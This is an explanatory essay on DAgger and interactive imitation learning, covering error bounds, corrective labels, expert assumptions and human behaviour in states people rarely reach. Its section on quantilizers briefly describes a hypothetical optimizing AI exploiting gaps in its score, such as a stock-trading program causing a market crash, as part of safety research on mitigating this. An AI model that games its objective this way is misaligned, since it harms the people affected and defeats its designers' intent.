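# Human corrective labels in states no human would reach: DAgger and interactive imitation learning

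## What is a corrective label, and why ask for one where no human would be?

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from examples of someone else doing it. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can describe, such as steering a car or gripping a wet cup. In the simplest version, the program copies a person's recorded choices and then acts alone. Interactive imitation learning adds a second stage, in which the half-trained program attempts the task and a person says what the right action would have been in the situations that came up. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced it, and researchers still build on it.

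### A drone in a forest

A year later, a group based mostly at Carnegie Mellon University used DAgger to train a small drone to fly between trees. The drone weighed 420 grams and carried one cheap forward-facing camera. It moved forward at a fixed speed and height, so the only thing to control was its sideways speed. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) first had a human pilot fly it with a joystick and recorded each camera image with the pilot's command at that moment. Most of the field's terms can be explained using this drone.

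A *state* is whatever about the situation at one step matters for the next action. For the drone, that means its position among the trees and its motion, which the software had to work out from the camera image, a smoothed record of recent commands and a couple of motion readings. States need not be physical. For programs that repair software, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the whole history so far: the task description, every action and every result returned.

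A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The drone's policy was simple. It computed a sideways speed as a weighted sum of image features. The pilot also has a policy in this sense, although nobody could write it down. The *horizon* is the number of steps in a task, usually written T and sometimes H. The drone received about ten commands a second, so ten seconds of flight has a horizon of about 100.

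*Behavioural cloning* means training a policy to predict recorded human actions in the states the humans visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents it as ordinary supervised learning, like training a spam filter on messages already sorted by hand. Here the input is an image and the known answer is a joystick command. The approach is appealing because it works with any standard learning algorithm, and it has been used successfully on real problems for decades. An early system called ALVINN learned highway driving by mapping camera images to steering angles.

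### Why a cloned policy drifts

Each command to a drone moves it and so determines what its camera shows a tenth of a second later, whereas a spam filter's classification of one message has no effect on which message arrives next.

That difference caused trouble in the forest. The pilot avoided trees fairly early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned policy turned a little late or a little too gently, and the drone ended up heading straight for a trunk at closer range than the pilot ever had. Only a hard turn would help at that point, and the recordings contained no hard turns from such a position for the policy to copy.

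Researchers use the terms covariate shift and distribution shift for this drift, in which the policy meets a different mix of states in use than in its training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* counts it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. In their survey of robot learning in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

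The drone's position in front of that trunk is an *unreached state*, meaning one that has zero or negligible probability when a human performs the task from the start. The definition includes "negligible" because a pilot could fly at a tree, but a competent one almost never does. Even a far larger set of ordinary recordings would therefore contain hardly any examples.

How bad can drift get? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard answer. Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If mistakes had no aftermath, T steps would bring about Tε of them on average. With drift, the expected number can be as high as T²ε. In terms of cost, if each step costs between 0 and 1, and J stands for the expected total over the task, then

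J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the rough reason. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error and gets every remaining step wrong.

In a ten-second flight (T = 100) with an error rate of one in a thousand, the drone would make 0.1 mistakes on average without drift. The worst-case figure, which grows with the square of T, is 10. Doubling the flight to twenty seconds doubles the no-drift figure to 0.2 but quadruples the worst-case figure to 40. At a hundred seconds, the worst-case figure is 1,000 mistakes, which is every command in the flight.

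This is an upper bound, and many tasks stay well below it, but on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon. Later work has shown that the growth depends a good deal on the setting. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. They proved that the gap to the expert grows at most linearly with the horizon if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, one policy serves for every time step, and the learner's candidate policies include the expert's own. That last condition looks hard to meet in the forest, where the candidates were weighted sums of image features and the expert was a person.

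Continuous actions, such as the drone's sideways speed, can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which small disturbances die away by themselves. Even so, the error in use of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The paper also shows that plain cloning works well if a smooth expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. That fits the forest flights, where the pilot flew too well to leave examples of getting out of trouble.

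### The DAgger loop

DAgger's remedy is to go and collect the missing examples. In the drone's case the procedure ran like this:

1. The pilot flies through the trees, and the software records each state with the pilot's command.
2. The researchers train a first policy on those recordings. So far this is plain behavioural cloning.
3. The policy flies the drone, bad commands included.
4. The pilot watches the camera stream and moves the joystick to show what the drone ought to be doing. The software records these commands but does not send them to the drone.
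5. The researchers add the new pairs of states and commands to all the old ones and train a new policy on the lot.
6. They return to step 3, and after some number of rounds they keep the policy that best matches the expert in the states it visits itself.

In step 4, the pilot supplies a *corrective label*, the action an expert gives for a state reached by the learner rather than the expert. In one frame from the forest study, the current policy is steering towards a tree in the middle of the picture, and the pilot's command points to the right. The drone carries on towards the tree because the policy controls it, but the image goes into the training set with the label "go right".

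*PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, separates three choices that people tend to conflate when describing such methods: who visits the state, who supplies the label, and whether the example joins the training data. In behavioural cloning, the human visits the states and labels them. In DAgger, after the first round, the program visits the states and the human labels them. Many of these states are ordinary, because even a mediocre policy spends much of its time flying past trees much as the pilot did. DAgger is useful because it also collects labels in states the human would not reach, though those labels are hard to interpret.

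DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds because a policy trained only on near-collisions would have little to learn normal flying from. The aim is a dataset that covers the states the policy is likely to meet. The general algorithm also allows the expert to control the system for some fraction of the time, with that fraction shrinking from round to round. This can help because the first policies are often bad enough to reach states that later ones will never see, and labels for those states are largely wasted. Even so, Ross and colleagues reported in their 2011 paper that it often works best to give the expert full control in the first round and none after that.

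In the drone study, three rounds were enough to visibly improve the drone's flying. Ross and colleagues first tested it indoors on 11 fixed layouts, most with one or two fake trees. In the layout whose flight paths they plotted, the policies from the first two rounds failed to avoid the two obstacles, but the policy from the third got past both. After that round, the pilot no longer had to step in on any of the 11 layouts. Outdoors, in a park with scattered trees, the final policy flew about 50 metres on average before failing, whereas the pilot had flown over 220 metres during the demonstrations and avoided every tree. Much of the remaining trouble came from the camera, which had a narrow field of view and could barely pick out thin branches, and it isn't clear that more labels would have fixed that.

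Each round had more data than the last, and from more relevant states, so comparing rounds doesn't show how much of the improvement came from labelling the drone's own states. The labels were also flawed, because a pilot whose joystick has no effect on the drone tends to oversteer. The theoretical case for DAgger is clearer. If the expert can recover from the learner's errors with few further mistakes, DAgger can reduce the growth in mistakes from quadratic to roughly linear in the number of steps.

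The expert does not have to be human. In the 2011 experiments, a person provided the labels for a racing game, and a near-optimal planning program provided them for Super Mario Bros. Li and colleagues use a larger language model to label the states that a smaller one reaches while fixing software bugs. Their smaller student model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 27.3% of the problems in a standard test set, 3.9 percentage points more than with the best rival training method they tried. For purposes like these a label only has to be good, but for some others it matters that the label comes from a human.

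### Quantilizers and the human base

One of them is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. It addresses the worry that a system which always takes the best-scoring action will find a strange one that exploits a gap in the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts instead from a *base distribution* of actions or whole trajectories that its designers trust to be fairly safe, and draws at random from the top fraction q of it, as ranked by the score. With q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth, which limits its expected harm to at most ten times that of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a big heap that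 contains one rotten apple, and then asks where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, because people rarely do anything catastrophic while doing a task, and a strategy that no person would think of gets almost no weight. Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so the blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a generative model on what people do and sampling from that.

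For a task with many steps, such a model is a cloned policy, and it has the same problem as the drone. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built quantilizers for three simulated tasks by cloning the best-scoring runs from recordings of human play. Carey points out that a quantilizer made this way has only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself. Once it leaves the region those samples cover, the network extrapolates its next action, regardless of what the person would have done. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the similar point that learned imitators in general only approximate the human policy that people trust, and it favours a more cautious imitator that can ask a human for help.

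A human base distribution is trusted because it describes what people do, but in a state people don't reach, there is almost no behavior to describe. DAgger's corrective labels seem like an obvious repair when such a distribution drifts, but the human has to supply them in those states. In drone flight, for example, the pilot labels a camera image of a nearby tree trunk by moving the joystick. Had the pilot been flying, the drone would have passed the trunk at a comfortable distance, so there is no recording of the pilot flying out of that spot to check the label against.

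## What does DAgger guarantee, and what does it assume about the expert?

In the forest study, three rounds of labels made a drone fly better. Ross and colleagues had already proved in 2011 that DAgger works under certain conditions. The conditions that matter most here are about the expert. Stating the algorithm exactly makes it easier to see where the expert comes into the proof.

### The algorithm line by line

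Write π* for the expert's policy and π̂ᵢ for the learner's policy in round i. Before the first round, the designers choose a set of candidate policies for the learner to pick from. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any candidate policy as π̂₁.
2. In round i, mix the expert and the learner into one policy, πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At every step, the expert's action controls the system with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner's action does.
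3. Run πᵢ through the task a number of times, for T steps each time.
4. For every state s that came up, record the pair (s, π*(s)), where π*(s) is the expert's action in s.
5. Add these pairs to D.
6. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on everything in D, and go back to line 2.
7. After N rounds, test the policies and keep the best one.

If designers set the mixing weight β to 1 in the first round, they don't have to invent a starting policy. After that, they can set β to zero or let it decay, for example by halving it each round. The proof only requires that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero. But even a small β changes which states come up in a long task. With β = 0.01 and T = 100, the learner completes a whole attempt without the expert's help only 37% of the time. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes another problem when the expert is a person, which is that constant switching between the policy's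 actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so people find it hard to give corrections.

### Why at least one policy must do well

The proof uses online learning, the theory of repeated choices. In each round, a learner makes a choice before seeing its loss. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

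In DAgger the choice is a policy, and the loss in round i is how often a policy disagrees with the expert in that round's states. Training on all the data so far picks the policy that would have done best over all the previous rounds, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. This strategy has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss is strongly convex for regularised linear regression, but generally not for deep neural networks.

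Let ε be the lowest average rate at which any single candidate policy disagrees with the expert over the states from all the rounds. Because DAgger has no regret, the average disagreement rate of its policies ends up close to ε or below it, with each policy measured in the states it reached itself. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so it disagrees with the expert in no more than about a fraction ε of the states it will meet. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because a cloned policy's error rate is measured in the states the expert reached.

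Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* that a guarantee about the average over rounds doesn't necessarily carry over to the last policy. This is a good reason to test the policies from every round, as line 7 does.

It remains to work out what a disagreement costs. Ross and colleagues use the *recovery cost* u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Imagine that the drone's policy flies the first 60 steps and the pilot flies the rest. Now imagine that the pilot takes over one step earlier. The two flights differ only in who chose the action at step 60, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance that the policy and the pilot disagree there. Moving the handover forward one step at a time, from the end of the flight to its start, turns the learner's flight into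 the pilot's flight in T such comparisons. Adding them up gives

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1).

As before, J is the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The O(1) term doesn't grow with T. The result holds after roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For a flight of T = 100 steps with ε = 0.01 and u = 2, cloning's bound of T²ε allows 100 extra units of cost. No 100-step flight can have a total cost above 100, so this bound rules nothing out. DAgger's bound allows 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 extra units, plus the constant.

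The comparison probably favors DAgger because it uses the same ε for both methods. For cloning, ε is the error rate in states the expert visits, while for DAgger it covers the states that any of the policies reached, including through mistakes, where the right actions may be harder to learn. If ε rose to 0.05 for that reason, DAgger's term would be 10. Gao and colleagues likewise stress that the bound depends on the loss achievable in the visited states and doesn't guarantee good performance from limited data. Ross and colleagues do give a version for limited data, in which the number of rounds grows with the square of uT.

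### What the expert has to supply

This argument makes two assumptions about the expert. Line 4 of the algorithm assumes that the expert can give an answer π*(s) for any state s the learner reaches, and the definition of u assumes that the expert can take over after a mistake and recover from it.

If the pilot can get the drone back onto a clear line within a few steps of any bad command, u is a small number that doesn't grow with the length of the flight. If one bad command close to a trunk makes a crash unavoidable, even a perfect pilot can't prevent it, and u can be as large as T. With u = 100, DAgger's term is 100, the same as cloning's. However, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that one variant of DAgger needs no more data than cloning even without any assumption about recovery. Because u depends on what the expert would do after the bad command, it varies with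 the pilot as well as the task. A skilled pilot may easily fly out of a gap between two trees where a beginner would crash.

If the cost counts the steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's, u can't exceed 1, however hard it is to recover from a mistake. The differences stop once the expert takes over, so one wrong action adds at most 1. This is the natural cost for someone who wants a copy of a person rather than good flying, such as the designer of a human base distribution. But the guarantee is then only that the copy will match π*(s), so what the designer gets depends on what π*(s) is.

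A planning program can compute an action for a hopeless position as readily as for a normal one. Cheng and colleagues assume an expert that the learner can query in any state, and they remark that such an expert is usually an algorithm. The assumption is much stronger when the expert is a person. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver who is sure of the right action in familiar traffic but may not be in a kind of emergency they have rarely met. They measure confidence by a margin, the probability of the expert's most likely answer minus the probability of the runner-up. A driver who would brake 55% of the time and swerve 45% has a margin of 0.1. For DAgger's guarantee to mean much with such an expert, the margin would have to be large in every state the learner might reach, which they consider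 unrealistic in practice.

Their own algorithm needs a large margin only in the states that someone would reach by always taking the expert's most likely action. It is still interactive because, as they prove, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from a noisy expert using recordings alone can grow like 2 to the power T, which is over a million for a task of 20 steps. Doubts about the expert's consistency therefore don't automatically favour going back to cloning. However, the algorithm aims only at the most likely action, so in the example above the learner would always brake, and the 45% of swerving would disappear. That may well be better driving, but it wouldn't accurately reflect what drivers do.

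The theory assumes that the expert's policy is defined even in states the expert never reaches, and Foster and colleagues constructed a problem that depends on this assumption. They took a task in which two possible experts are hard to tell apart and added a state that the expert never visits, but where the expert's action would reveal which of the two it is. A learner that deliberately steers there can identify the expert almost at once, whereas cloning and ordinary DAgger make no use of that state and need many more runs. This works if the expert is a mathematical function with a value in every state. It may not work for a person, whose reaction in a state they never reach might have little to do with how they behave elsewhere.

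Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, worked out when recordings of the expert are enough, so that nobody has to label the states the learner reaches. The answer depends on the ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. If the learner is in some state 10% of the time and the expert 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, and a large set of recordings will contain some examples of what to do there. They show that as long as the ratio is bounded, a simulator can make up for the difference without further questions to the expert. If the expert never visits the state, the ratio is infinite, and they conclude that a learner that can't represent the expert's policy exactly then needs an interactive method such as DAgger. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants human data, because the labels are indispensable in the states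 where it's least clear that a person has a settled answer to give.

### When the label isn't what the expert would do

DAgger's bound assumes that the label is the expert's real action. Suppose the two differ in a fraction δ of the states the learned policy visits, as when a drone pilot oversteers because the joystick has no effect. The 2011 paper doesn't cover this case, but its argument extends to it in a few lines.

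The learner disagrees with the labels in a fraction ε of the states, and the labels disagree with the expert's real actions in a fraction δ. Wherever the learner's action differs from the real one, at least one of those two disagreements must be present. So the learner departs from the expert's real behaviour in at most ε + δ of the states, and this sum can replace ε in the bound:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε + δ) + O(1).

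With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2 as before, a δ of 0.1 raises the 2 to 2 × 100 × 0.11 = 22. Of the 22, 20 come from errors in the labels. Better training can't remove them, because a policy that fits the labels perfectly also reproduces their errors.

A cost of 22 is still well under cloning's 100, and the two bounds don't meet until δ reaches 0.49, so on these numbers DAgger could work with a lot of bad labelling if only cost matters. But if the aim is a faithful copy of a person, δ = 0.1 means the copy may do something the person wouldn't in a tenth of the states it visits, even if those actions add little to the cost.

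The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, which may be smaller in practice because some wrong labels are harmless and some are better than what the expert would have done. If the pilot's errors are random, sometimes too far left and sometimes too far right, a learner with enough data can average them out and end up closer to the pilot's real behaviour than the labels are. But the learner will copy a systematic error, such as oversteering every time a tree trunk looms up.

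### A kart, a plumber and some handwriting

The racing game in the 2011 experiments was Super Tux Kart, in which a person steered a kart on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed and could fall off the edge at any point, after which the game put it back in the middle of the track. The learner received an image of the screen shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second with a linear rule. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

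Cloning didn't improve with more expert laps. The laps were all much alike and had hardly any examples of getting back from the edge. The researchers also tried SMILe, an earlier interactive method that keeps a random mixture of policies, and its kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the planning program that supplied the labels could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each button press. The learner got only a description of the screen around Mario and some recent history. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against one, and the cloned policy got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same places, but the planner labelled those states and later policies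 learned to get free. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average when the planner had control in the first round only, and 3,030 when β, the planner's share of control, was halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the planner unstuck Mario and produced more varied data. When β shrank by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower.

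The DAgger paper also reports an experiment on handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help with the next. The "expert" is the word's known spelling, so the right answer is known in every state. Reading each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

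These results are good, but they provide little evidence about whether a person's labels are faithful. This is barely a concern for the planner, because the program that supplies the label is the same one that would play on from there. The experiment with the human expert measured falls per lap and didn't compare the steering labels with what the same person would have done at the wheel. Falling also had little consequence, since the kart was just put back in the middle of the track. The labels were evidently good enough to keep the kart on the road, which is all the experiment was meant to show.

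### Correct labels can mislead too

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) proved in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that DAgger can fail even when every label is correct.

Their example is a walk down a small tree, with three choices between left and right. The expert's answer is left at the top, left both times in the left branch, and right both times in the right branch. Choosing left at the top still leads to the right branch with probability μ, which can be as high as 1/4, while choosing right always leads there. The learner has only two candidate policies, "always left" and "always right", and training picks whichever one agrees with more of the labels.

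With μ = 1/4, "always left" is the better policy. It never disagrees with the expert in the left branch and does so twice in the right branch, so it averages 0.5 disagreements per walk. "Always right" disagrees once on every walk, at the top.

If DAgger starts with a single demonstration, there is a 1/4 chance that the expert lands in the right branch and the recorded labels are left, right, right. The learner then begins with the majority label, "always right". It walks into the right branch every time, and the expert again answers left, right, right. Each walk adds two right labels and one left, so further rounds never change what the learner does. With two demonstrations, both have to land in the right branch for right to be the majority, which has a 1/16 chance. More demonstrations make this very unlikely, but the chance never reaches zero. Cloning avoids the problem in the long run because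 the expert's own walks produce on average 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights, so with enough of them the learner is certain to choose "always left".

The theorem of Ross and colleagues still holds here, even though the learner is stuck with a policy that has twice the cost of the alternative. Their ε compares the learner with the best candidate in the states the learner visited. In the right branch, that candidate is "always right", with one disagreement in three steps. If cost counts disagreements, then u = 1, T = 3 and ε = 1/3, so the bound allows one unit of extra cost, which is exactly what the policy incurs.

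Laskey and colleagues also describe a less artificial case. A racing car comes to a fork between a paved road and a muddy track full of obstacles, and a poor first policy takes the muddy track. The expert labels the paved road as correct at the fork, but after that labels each state with the best way to drive through the mud. The policy soon agrees with the expert nearly everywhere, so it does well by DAgger's measure even though it keeps losing the race.

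Two simulations show when this matters. In one, a point-like robot had to cross a plane to reach a goal. In a region beyond the goal, the robot became four times as heavy and needed a different controller. The simulated expert had the right controller for each region, but the learner had to use a single linear rule everywhere. The expert's demonstrations never entered the heavy region, so cloning only had to learn the light one, and it converged to the expert's performance. DAgger's robot did enter the heavy region and collected correct labels there. DAgger then tried to fit one rule to both regions and failed to converge over 200 trials. The labels from the heavy region made the policy worse in the states the expert does visit.

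The other simulation used 100 randomly generated 15-by-15 grid worlds. The robot had to reach a goal square and stay there while avoiding penalty squares, which made up 8% of the grid, and its moves didn't always go as intended. The expert was a program that computed the optimal action for every square. When the learner was a linear classifier, too simple to represent the expert's policy, DAgger clearly beat cloning, though neither matched the expert. When the learner was a decision tree with a depth of 100, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. Adding random errors to the labels, with a probability of 0.3, slowed both methods down, but both still matched the expert because errors that aren't systematic average out. Human errors may not average out in this way. When ten people taught a real robot in the same paper, corrective labels led to worse policies than ordinary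 demonstrations did.

### Richer learners and the cost of each action

Giving the learner more than two policies can solve the problem in the tree example. If the learner can go left in one branch and right in the other, labels from the right branch no longer affect its choice in the left branch. The same solution works for the robot on the plane if its rule can differ between regions. Laskey and colleagues accept this but warn that a more expressive learner may need more data.

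A richer learner also weakens the case for using DAgger. Spencer and colleagues argue that cloning is enough if the learner can represent the expert exactly and has plenty of data. They found that the field's standard benchmarks are easy in this way, so cloning does very well on them. Foster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They proved that if the learner's candidate policies include the expert's, no interactive method beats cloning with the logarithmic loss on every problem, even when recovery is easy.

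Corrective labels can still help a great deal on particular problems, and Foster and colleagues built one with only two steps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second action is simple to learn whatever the first action was. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the simple correction, which takes only a handful of attempts. Real tasks may well have this structure. For example, a drone that can't copy a pilot's early turn might still learn to dodge, but it would then spend its time in states that the pilot avoids and depend permanently on labels there.

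The other reply is to treat some disagreements as worse than others. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always says "straight on", which is very easy to imitate. A method that only counts agreements could therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

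Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), uses the cost of each action. The current policy runs until a randomly chosen step. The learner then tries an action, and the expert takes over and finishes the task. The software records the state, the action tried and the total cost from that step on. After many runs, the learner trains on these records to choose actions with a low expected cost, rather than actions that match the expert's. Driving over the edge now has an enormous cost. The cost of turning onto the muddy track includes the whole delay that follows, even if the expert drives well in the mud.

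As the number of rounds grows, the bound on the extra cost now approaches T times the best candidate policy's average extra cost per decision, compared with the lowest-cost action in each state. The recovery cost u no longer appears as a separate factor, because the data now include the cost of each mistake, which removes the need for a worst-case assumption.

AggreVaTe needs a measure of cost, and people often turn to imitation because they can't write one down. It is also slow, because a whole run can yield only one estimate, while DAgger would get a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

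The expert can also be too skilled for the learner to imitate. Suppose there is a short route along a narrow road with a cliff on either side, and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road safely, so the records show good results from turning onto it. If no candidate policy can stay on that road, the learner still turns onto it and eventually drives off the edge, although it could have managed the safe route. Sekhari and colleagues showed that methods like AggreVaTe can also fail with a noisy expert, because they judge an action by letting that expert finish the task.

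The two methods require quite different work from a human expert. Under DAgger, the drone pilot moves a joystick that doesn't control the drone, whereas AggreVaTe would require the pilot to fly it away from the trunk. Even then, the algorithm keeps only the cost of that flight and discards the pilot's commands.

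## What counts as genuine human behaviour in a state no human reaches?

In DAgger's theory, the expert's action π*(s) depends only on the state s, and how the expert got there makes no difference. That suits the Super Mario planner, which computes the same button press either way. People are less tidy. What a pilot does near a tree depends partly on things outside s, such as how tired they are and whether they saw the tree coming. So the question "what would a human do here?" can have at least three answers:

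- *Arrival behaviour* is what people who got into the state by their own actions do there.
- *Placement behaviour* is what a person would do if someone put them into the state and gave them control.
- *Advice* is what a person says should be done in the state, without having to do it.

For most of a drone flight, the three kinds of pilot would agree. With open air ahead, a pilot who flew there, a pilot who has just received the controls and a pilot recommending actions from a screen would all choose to go straight on. Just in front of a tree trunk, their choices can differ. Pilots who fly themselves into that position are probably beginners or people who have stopped paying attention, and they may do nothing until it is too late. A good pilot who received the controls there would swerve. The same pilot, watching a screen and moving a joystick that has no effect on the drone, might ask for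 a harder swerve than they would actually fly.

### What recordings can settle

Arrival behaviour is a conditional probability. Let P(s) be the probability that a person doing the task from the start gets into state s, and P(a, s) the probability that they get into s and take action a there. Then

P(a | s) = P(a, s) / P(s).

If 1,000 out of a million recorded flights pass through some state, and the pilot turns right in 800 of them, the estimated probability of turning right in that state is 0.8. If no person ever reaches the state, both counts are zero however many human flights are recorded, and 0/0 is undefined. A model that turns right there 99% of the time and a model that turns right 1% of the time fit the recordings equally well, because the recordings contain no cases from that state.

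If no two camera images are exactly alike, every exact state has probability zero, including the ordinary ones. The usual fix is to use probability densities, which in effect pool each state with others very close to it. This works for open air between trees, where there are many similar images, but not in front of the trunk if the recordings contain nothing similar.

When P(s) is tiny but above zero, arrival behaviour still exists, but measuring it takes a lot of data. Estimating the share of right turns to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 examples. If one flight in a million reaches the state, collecting them takes about 100 million flights.

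A corrective label in a state that people never reach can therefore record only placement behaviour or advice, because there is no arrival behaviour to record. The forest pilot's joystick commands were advice by this definition, since the pilot didn't have to fly the result. But they were also quick, trained hand movements in response to a live image, so they may have come close to placement behaviour. A few studies with robots have tried to measure how close such labels come.

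The definition of placement behaviour is also incomplete, because "put into the state" doesn't specify how much warning the person gets, what they know about the last few seconds, or whether they expected to be given control. People often react late when they suddenly take over from a machine, so a pilot with two seconds' notice and a pilot with none may well act differently in the same state. Anyone who measures placement behaviour has to choose these conditions, and that choice partly determines the result.

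### A car facing the wrong way

Facing oncoming traffic on a motorway is a state drivers almost never reach, but the authorities have studied it in some detail. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a study of such crashes, covering 1,566 between 2004 and 2009. According to the NTSB's *Wrong Way Driving Presentations*, 60–70% of wrong-way drivers were impaired by alcohol. The board also investigated nine of the collisions itself, and in seven of them the wrong-way driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.15, compared with the usual US limit of 0.08. New Jersey 101.5's *Wrong-Way Crashes Claim Hundreds of Lives* reported from the same study that drivers over 70 made up 15% of the wrong-way drivers but only 3% of the drivers they hit.

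The pattern seems to hold in later figures from AAA, the American motoring association, in which 60.1% of about 2,900 wrong-way drivers were at or above the legal alcohol limit and 36% had practically no alcohol in their blood. All these numbers come from crashes, so they leave out drivers who noticed the mistake and turned round in time. Sober drivers are presumably better at noticing, so drunk drivers probably make up less than 60% of everyone who ever faces the wrong way.

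Still, the people who arrive in this state are clearly an unusual group, and that is enough to separate arrival behaviour from placement behaviour. Let k stand for the driver's condition, drunk or sober. Then

arrival: P(a | s) = Σₖ P(a | s, k) P(k | s)

placement: P(a | placed in s) = Σₖ P(a | s, k) P(k)

Both formulas average over drunk and sober drivers. Arrival behaviour weights the two groups by their shares among drivers who end up facing the wrong way, while placement behaviour uses their shares among all drivers.

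The arrival and placement probabilities can differ a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2% of all drivers on the road are drunk, but 60% of wrong-way drivers are. (For both to be true, a drunk driver must be about 74 times as likely as a sober one to end up facing the wrong way.) Suppose also that a sober driver in that position pulls over onto the shoulder 90% of the time, and a drunk one 20% of the time. The arrival probability of pulling over is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. The placement probability is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The two calculations differ only in the proportion of drivers who are drunk, not in how drunk or sober drivers behave.

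Someone watching a video of the scene may give yet another answer. They might recommend pulling over in every case. With a good view of the road, they might spot a gap in the traffic and recommend a U-turn that no driver could safely judge at night through a windscreen. They might also recommend something they would be too frightened or too clumsy to do themselves. In the crash data, the closest equivalent to such an adviser is a passenger, who can see the road but doesn't steer. The AAA Foundation, AAA's research arm, compared wrong-way drivers with the right-way drivers in the same fatal crashes from 2010 to 2018 and found that drivers with passengers had lower odds of being the wrong-way driver. Perhaps passengers speak up, or perhaps people drink less when they are driving someone home.

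Making the driver's condition part of the state might remove the problem. "Facing the wrong way, drunk" and "facing the wrong way, sober" would then be separate states, each with its own action probabilities. Within each state, arrival and placement behaviour would agree if condition is all that differs between drivers who arrive there and drivers who are placed there. But this splits the few available recordings further, and sober drivers supply fewer of them per driver than drunk drivers do. It is also unclear which state's action probabilities should apply to the learner, which is neither drunk nor sober.

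A cloned policy usually reaches a strange state through accumulated statistical errors, not for the reasons people do. Perfectly copying the people who got there on their own could therefore make matters worse. If a program drifted onto the wrong carriageway, most of the human examples from such places would come from drunk drivers, and it would copy them. A designer who wants the program to recover the way people do would presumably want to know what a sober driver does when placed there. That is a sensible aim, but it differs from matching the frequencies in the recordings, which made human behaviour look trustworthy in the first place.

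### Letting the expert refuse to answer

So far we have assumed that the expert names an action. An expert with no settled answer could instead be allowed to say that the state itself is the problem.

This idea comes from work on active imitation learning, in which the learner chooses which states to ask about and tries to ask about as few as possible. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) gives the example of balancing a bicycle. A learner that picks its questions without regard to where the expert goes will ask what to do when the bicycle is already falling and no action can prevent the crash. The answer is of little use, and a human expert would see the labelling as wasted effort.

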